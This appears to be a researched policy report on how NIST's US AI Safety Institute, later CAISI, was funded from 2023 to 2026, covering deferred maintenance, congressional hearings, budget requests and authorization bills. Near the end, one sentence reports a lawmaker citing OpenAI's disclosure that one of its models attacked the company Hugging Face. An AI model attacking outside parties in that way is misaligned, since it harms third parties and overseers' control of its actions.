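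The maintenance backlog had more than doubled since May 2021, when appropriators put it at $500 million at a House hearing. Part of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than new damage, since construction costs rose by nearly 50 percent in the two years before June 2023. NIST's problem is not unusual. Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST* (2024) cites a 2019 backlog of $16.4 billion at the Interior Department, a much larger agency.

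### Effects on the institute

AISI's work was mostly computing. Testing a language model does not require a vibration-free room, and the computers can be in another building or state. Most of the worst damage at NIST was in physics, chemistry and biology laboratories, where a small change in temperature can ruin a measurement. Vaughn pointed out that, unlike office staff, scientists who need tightly controlled conditions cannot work from home.

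Bad buildings could still affect the institute directly. Boulder lost power about once a month, and researchers there lost tens of thousands of hours to outages between August 2019 and April 2020, according to Blatt (2023), in *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission*. One flood in Gaithersburg drenched racks of servers. The National Academies committee also found that NIST's computer networks had a significant maintenance backlog, and objected that the agency was paying for network needs out of its construction budget. The institute could avoid much of this by renting computing power elsewhere, but its staff would still depend on NIST's networks when they worked on campus.

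Recruitment was probably a bigger problem. NIST could not make up for its lower salaries with pleasant offices. Vaughn had heard of staff telling others not to bother applying because of the facilities. The number of AI researchers this put off is unknown, and salary must have mattered more to most of them.

Building upkeep also competed with the institute for money, but indirectly. AISI's $10 million came from the research account, not the repair budget. NIST's laboratories pay 31 percent of their budgets into an internal fund for shared costs, including security, finance, human resources and some maintenance. If AISI paid the usual rate, $3.1 million of a $10 million budget would have gone to that fund. Some researchers also spent their own grants and program money to protect their equipment.

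Closing the institute and spending its full $10 million on NIST's buildings would have covered only about 2 percent of the $420 million a year they needed, by the lowest estimate.

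## The May 2024 hearing and the later search for funds

On May 22, 2024, a little over two months after Congress cut NIST's budget, Laurie Locascio testified to the full House Science Committee about the administration's request for fiscal year 2025. Members of both parties told her that NIST was short of resources. Lucas's main concern was the tasks the White House had added, while Lofgren's was the budget cut.

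### What the members said

In his opening statement, Chairman Frank Lucas (2024) praised NIST's AI research and said he was pleased that the administration recognized the agency's expertise. But he called its resources "spread exceptionally thin" and feared that the new work would distract from "core NIST programs". He also objected to the executive order's short deadlines and, as the committee had in its December 2023 letter, warned against rushed work. He did not propose more money for NIST in the statement.

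In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities*, Lofgren (2024) faulted Congress for cutting NIST's budget after giving it leading roles in AI, semiconductors and other national priorities. She said Congress "seems poised to do so again this year". She also blamed "budget cuts driven by the majority party" for the National Vulnerability Database's backlog, but this claim is weaker because the backlog began before Congress passed the 2024 cut.

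Suzanne Bonamici, who had questioned the small AI request a year earlier, also faulted Congress for repeatedly giving NIST prominent responsibilities without "the resources that it needs", according to Nextgov. She and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked how AISI would have to scale back if its funding stayed low. In the replies that Nextgov and FedScoop quote, Locascio said the work would be very hard but did not name anything she would drop.

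Valerie Foushee was more concerned with what AISI would do than with how much money it had. She saw "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of the institute and asked whether it would concentrate on existential threats at the expense of the harms "confronting us right now". Locascio replied that it would focus on "safety science", including tests of large language models, and promised that all its work would be science-based. His answer did not settle which kind of harm would come first, because researchers can study either scientifically.

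Locascio gave Lucas a more specific written answer after the hearing. It listed cyber operations, synthetic content, harm to individuals and communities, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological dangers among the subjects AISI would cover. The list includes both kinds of harm but does not rank them, and the ranking would matter a great deal with a small budget.

### On schedule but short of money

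Lucas asked about progress on the executive order, and Locascio told him NIST was "on target to meet all" of its deadlines. She also said NIST was spending $6 million on AISI and that continuing the institute's work would be "very, very tough" without more money. If NIST could do everything the president had asked on its existing budget, one could fairly ask why it needed an increase.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different work. Most of the order's deadlines were for documents, which existing staff could draft if they put other projects aside. Some of the hardest work, such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, only had to begin by the deadline. As evidence of progress, Locascio pointed to recent publications on synthetic content, a draft plan for international AI standards, and the vision paper AISI had released the day before the hearing.

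Testing models has no such end point, because each new model needs new tests and the people and computers to run them. NIST could therefore meet every deadline in 2024 and still be unable to run a serious testing program in 2025. Locascio made roughly this point when she told members that "so much more is asked of us" than the order requires.

Locascio's assurance that the work was on schedule concerned only timing, so it did not answer Lucas's worry about haste. NIST's laboratories were also bearing part of the work's cost. Locascio told the committee that NIST had asked for extra money partly so that AISI would not take resources from its other AI research, including work on the AI Risk Management Framework.

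Lucas later asked why AISI had taken until May to publish its vision paper. Locascio answered that the institute's director had been appointed only on February 7 and had needed about three months to build a team and consult outside groups. The institute was more than six months old when the paper came out, which suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing slowing it down.

### The $50 million request

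The administration asked for $1.5 billion for NIST in fiscal year 2025 (Locascio, 2024, *Testimony of Dr. Laurie Locascio*). Congress had provided $1.46 billion for 2024, but that total included $303 million for community projects, which presidents do not normally request, so comparing the two totals understates the increase sought for the rest of NIST's budget. The table leaves those projects out and uses Szakal's figures for 2024.

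| $ million | Fiscal year 2024 | Request for 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratories | 857.2 | 975.0 | +117.8 (+14%) |
| NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 311.5 | +223.7 (+255%) |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| **NIST's own work** | **1,157.0** | **1,498.5** | **+341.5 (+30%)** |

About two-thirds of the increase was for buildings. The $311.5 million was still well below the $420 million a year that the National Academies committee had given as the minimum. More than half of it, $178.3 million, would have paid to finish modernizing one building, where NIST makes the radiation measurements on which mammogram doses are based.

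The request for the laboratories included $50 million for the executive order and AISI. Lucas asked Locascio in writing to justify the "$50 million price tag" for the institute. Locascio explained that AISI would get only $40.1 million and that the other $9.9 million would expand AI research in NIST's laboratories. The institute's share was still almost seven times what NIST was spending on it in May.

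Locascio wrote that AISI was going to pilot tests of the most advanced models before their release, and that the money would turn this pilot into "a reliable apparatus" for finding serious risks. It would also pay for voluntary guidelines, new ways to test models and their safeguards, and work with other governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. She also argued that the government needed to recruit AI experts and build its own tools, datasets and testing facilities because foreign governments and private companies were spending billions on more advanced models.

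This was a good case for a larger institute but a weak one for $40.1 million in particular. In her answer, Locascio did not estimate how many people AISI would hire, what computing would cost, or how many models it could test in a year. She also did not explain what the institute could do with $20 million instead.

The size of the increase is also unclear. Locascio put it at $41.7 million, Axios reported $47.5 million, and supporters of the request used $48 million. The figures probably differ because the sources counted different amounts of existing money. An increase of $41.7 million to a total of $50 million implies that NIST already had $8.3 million for this work, while an increase of $47.5 million implies $2.5 million.

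### A wide coalition and another proposed cut

A month before the hearing, more than 80 organizations sent a letter asking the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees to fund the AI request in full. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) organized the letter with the Center for AI Safety, the consumer group Public Knowledge, the software trade association BSA, and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signers called immediate and adequate funding essential to NIST's AI mission and objected to the 2024 cuts.

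The letter's signers rarely agree on AI policy. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Retail Federation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. Companies may have had their own reason to support NIST, which offered them testing and standards but had no power to regulate them. Carnegie Mellon University, another signer, received a $6 million NIST grant for AI research five months later. These interests make the letter weaker evidence that $48 million was the right amount, but it still shows the request had support well beyond NIST and the administration.

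The House Appropriations Committee's chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, planned instead to cut nondefense spending by 6 percent in 2025 and raise defense spending by 1 percent, according to AIP. This was an overall target, so NIST's cut could have been larger or smaller, though Axios reported that NIST also faced a 6 percent cut. A cut of that size to NIST's whole 2024 budget would have been about $88 million. When Lofgren asked at the hearing whether such a cut would cost jobs, Locascio said, "we will have to consider that" (FedScoop). NIST had spared its permanent staff in 2024, but it could not repeat all of that year's savings.

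### Ten million dollars from another fund

In July 2024, the Technology Modernization Fund, which Biden's order had encouraged agencies to use for AI projects, gave the Commerce Department $10 million for AISI, separate from NIST's budget. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the fund, wrote that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. AISI would create tools, test models and safeguards, and issue guidance. GSA expected this to save the government billions of dollars but did not explain how it had reached that estimate.

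The fund normally pays for work such as replacing old computer systems, so the award had to serve federal agencies. But the award's purpose overlapped heavily with AISI's main work. The project description in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* includes evaluating models for "dual-use" capabilities, the same kind of danger the executive order had told NIST to study.

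The award matched the most that Congress had allowed NIST to spend on AISI in 2024, and NIST did not have to take the money from its laboratories. But it was a single award, so NIST could not count on it to pay salaries every year. NIST may also have to repay some of it, because the fund usually requires agencies to repay part of what they receive. The fund's page lists the project's "repayment status" as 20 percent but does not explain the term. It could mean that NIST owes $2 million, or that it has paid back a fifth of some other amount. The page also shows that the fund has transferred the full $10 million and that NIST has committed $6.2 million of it.

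### The committee's bill

On September 9, 2024, Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* in the U.S. House of Representatives, with Lucas and Lofgren as cosponsors. The bill would have given AISI's work a basis in law for the first time, under the new name Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

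The center would study how to measure the reliability, security and safety of AI systems, evaluate what they can do, and help develop voluntary standards. A consortium much like the existing one would support it. The bill would give the center no power to regulate or to require companies to share data. It would also bar any government agency from regulating a company using information that the company gave NIST for this work. These protections would make companies more willing to cooperate.

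Several provisions addressed the committee's earlier concerns about money and research quality:

- NIST would send Congress a yearly report with the center's budget, goals and measures of success.
- Employees, consortium members and the public could report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously.
- The center would have to avoid duplicating the work of NIST's laboratories, and to draw on computing, data and software from companies, universities and other agencies.
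- NIST could keep hiring critical technical experts outside the normal federal process for two more years, until 2029.

The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 and nothing after that, although the center would have lasted six years.

### "More than enough"

The committee debated the bill on September 11 at a markup, a meeting where members amend bills and vote on them. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript. Lofgren supported the bill but said it "significantly underfunds" the work it authorized. She also thought renaming AISI was unnecessary and would cause confusion at home and abroad.

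Stevens, who had led the House request for $10 million in February, now argued that $10 million was too little. She told the committee that Britain had put more than $100 million into its AI safety institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. She did not say how many years these sums covered, so they may not be comparable to one year's authorization. Stevens offered an amendment that, according to Lucas, would have removed the dollar figure from the bill, then withdrew it to avoid delaying the committee's agenda.

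Lucas said that $10 million a year was "more than enough to do its work at the present time", and that removing the figure would amount to "a blank check". But the bill as introduced authorized $10 million for one year only, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), written three months after the markup, still describes a single sum of $10 million. An open-ended authorization would not have been a blank check either, because appropriators would still have set the amount each year.

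Lucas also said that NIST had spent $5 million "in total on all of its AI work" in fiscal year 2024, and that the bill would therefore double its AI spending. This cannot be right, since Locascio had told his committee in May that NIST was spending $6 million on AISI alone, in addition to its laboratory research. Lucas may have given a different figure, because the transcript has several obvious errors, or he may have meant a narrower category of spending. If he did mean $5 million for all AI work, he greatly understated the budget he was comparing the bill with.

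His May statement helps explain his position. If appropriators did not add money to match a larger authorization, NIST might have come under pressure to take more from the core programs he wanted to protect, just as it had paid for AISI out of its research budget in 2024. But a low authorization also weakened the case that the institute's supporters could make to appropriators for more money.

The committee added to the center's duties without changing its funding. It adopted one amendment from Stevens that made privacy and confidentiality a focus of the center's work, and another from Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, that added labor organizations as collaborators. On the same day, the committee approved a separate bill to authorize $5 million a year for five years for NIST's work on engineering biology and screening synthetic DNA. The total of $25 million was two and a half times what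 it authorized for the AI center.

The committee approved the bill for the AI center by voice vote in September, but the bill went no further. On December 18, the Congressional Budget Office still listed it as awaiting the committee's formal report, and the history in AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* ends with the committee vote. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

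### Funding since 2024

The $50 million request failed too. Congress funded NIST for fiscal year 2025 with a full-year continuing resolution, as NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows. Such a resolution mostly continues the previous year's funding. The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, got $10 million in 2025 and again in 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget stayed flat for three years while AI models became far more capable.

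In June 2026, the House Science Committee tried again, unanimously approving the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST, again without regulatory power (House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought it was too early to know exactly what the center would need. Lofgren said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July, Obernolte said the center would probably need close to $100 million a year, and cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, especially to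 recruit experts who could earn more at private companies.

Congress has not yet settled NIST's budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The government is running on another temporary measure, which expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.
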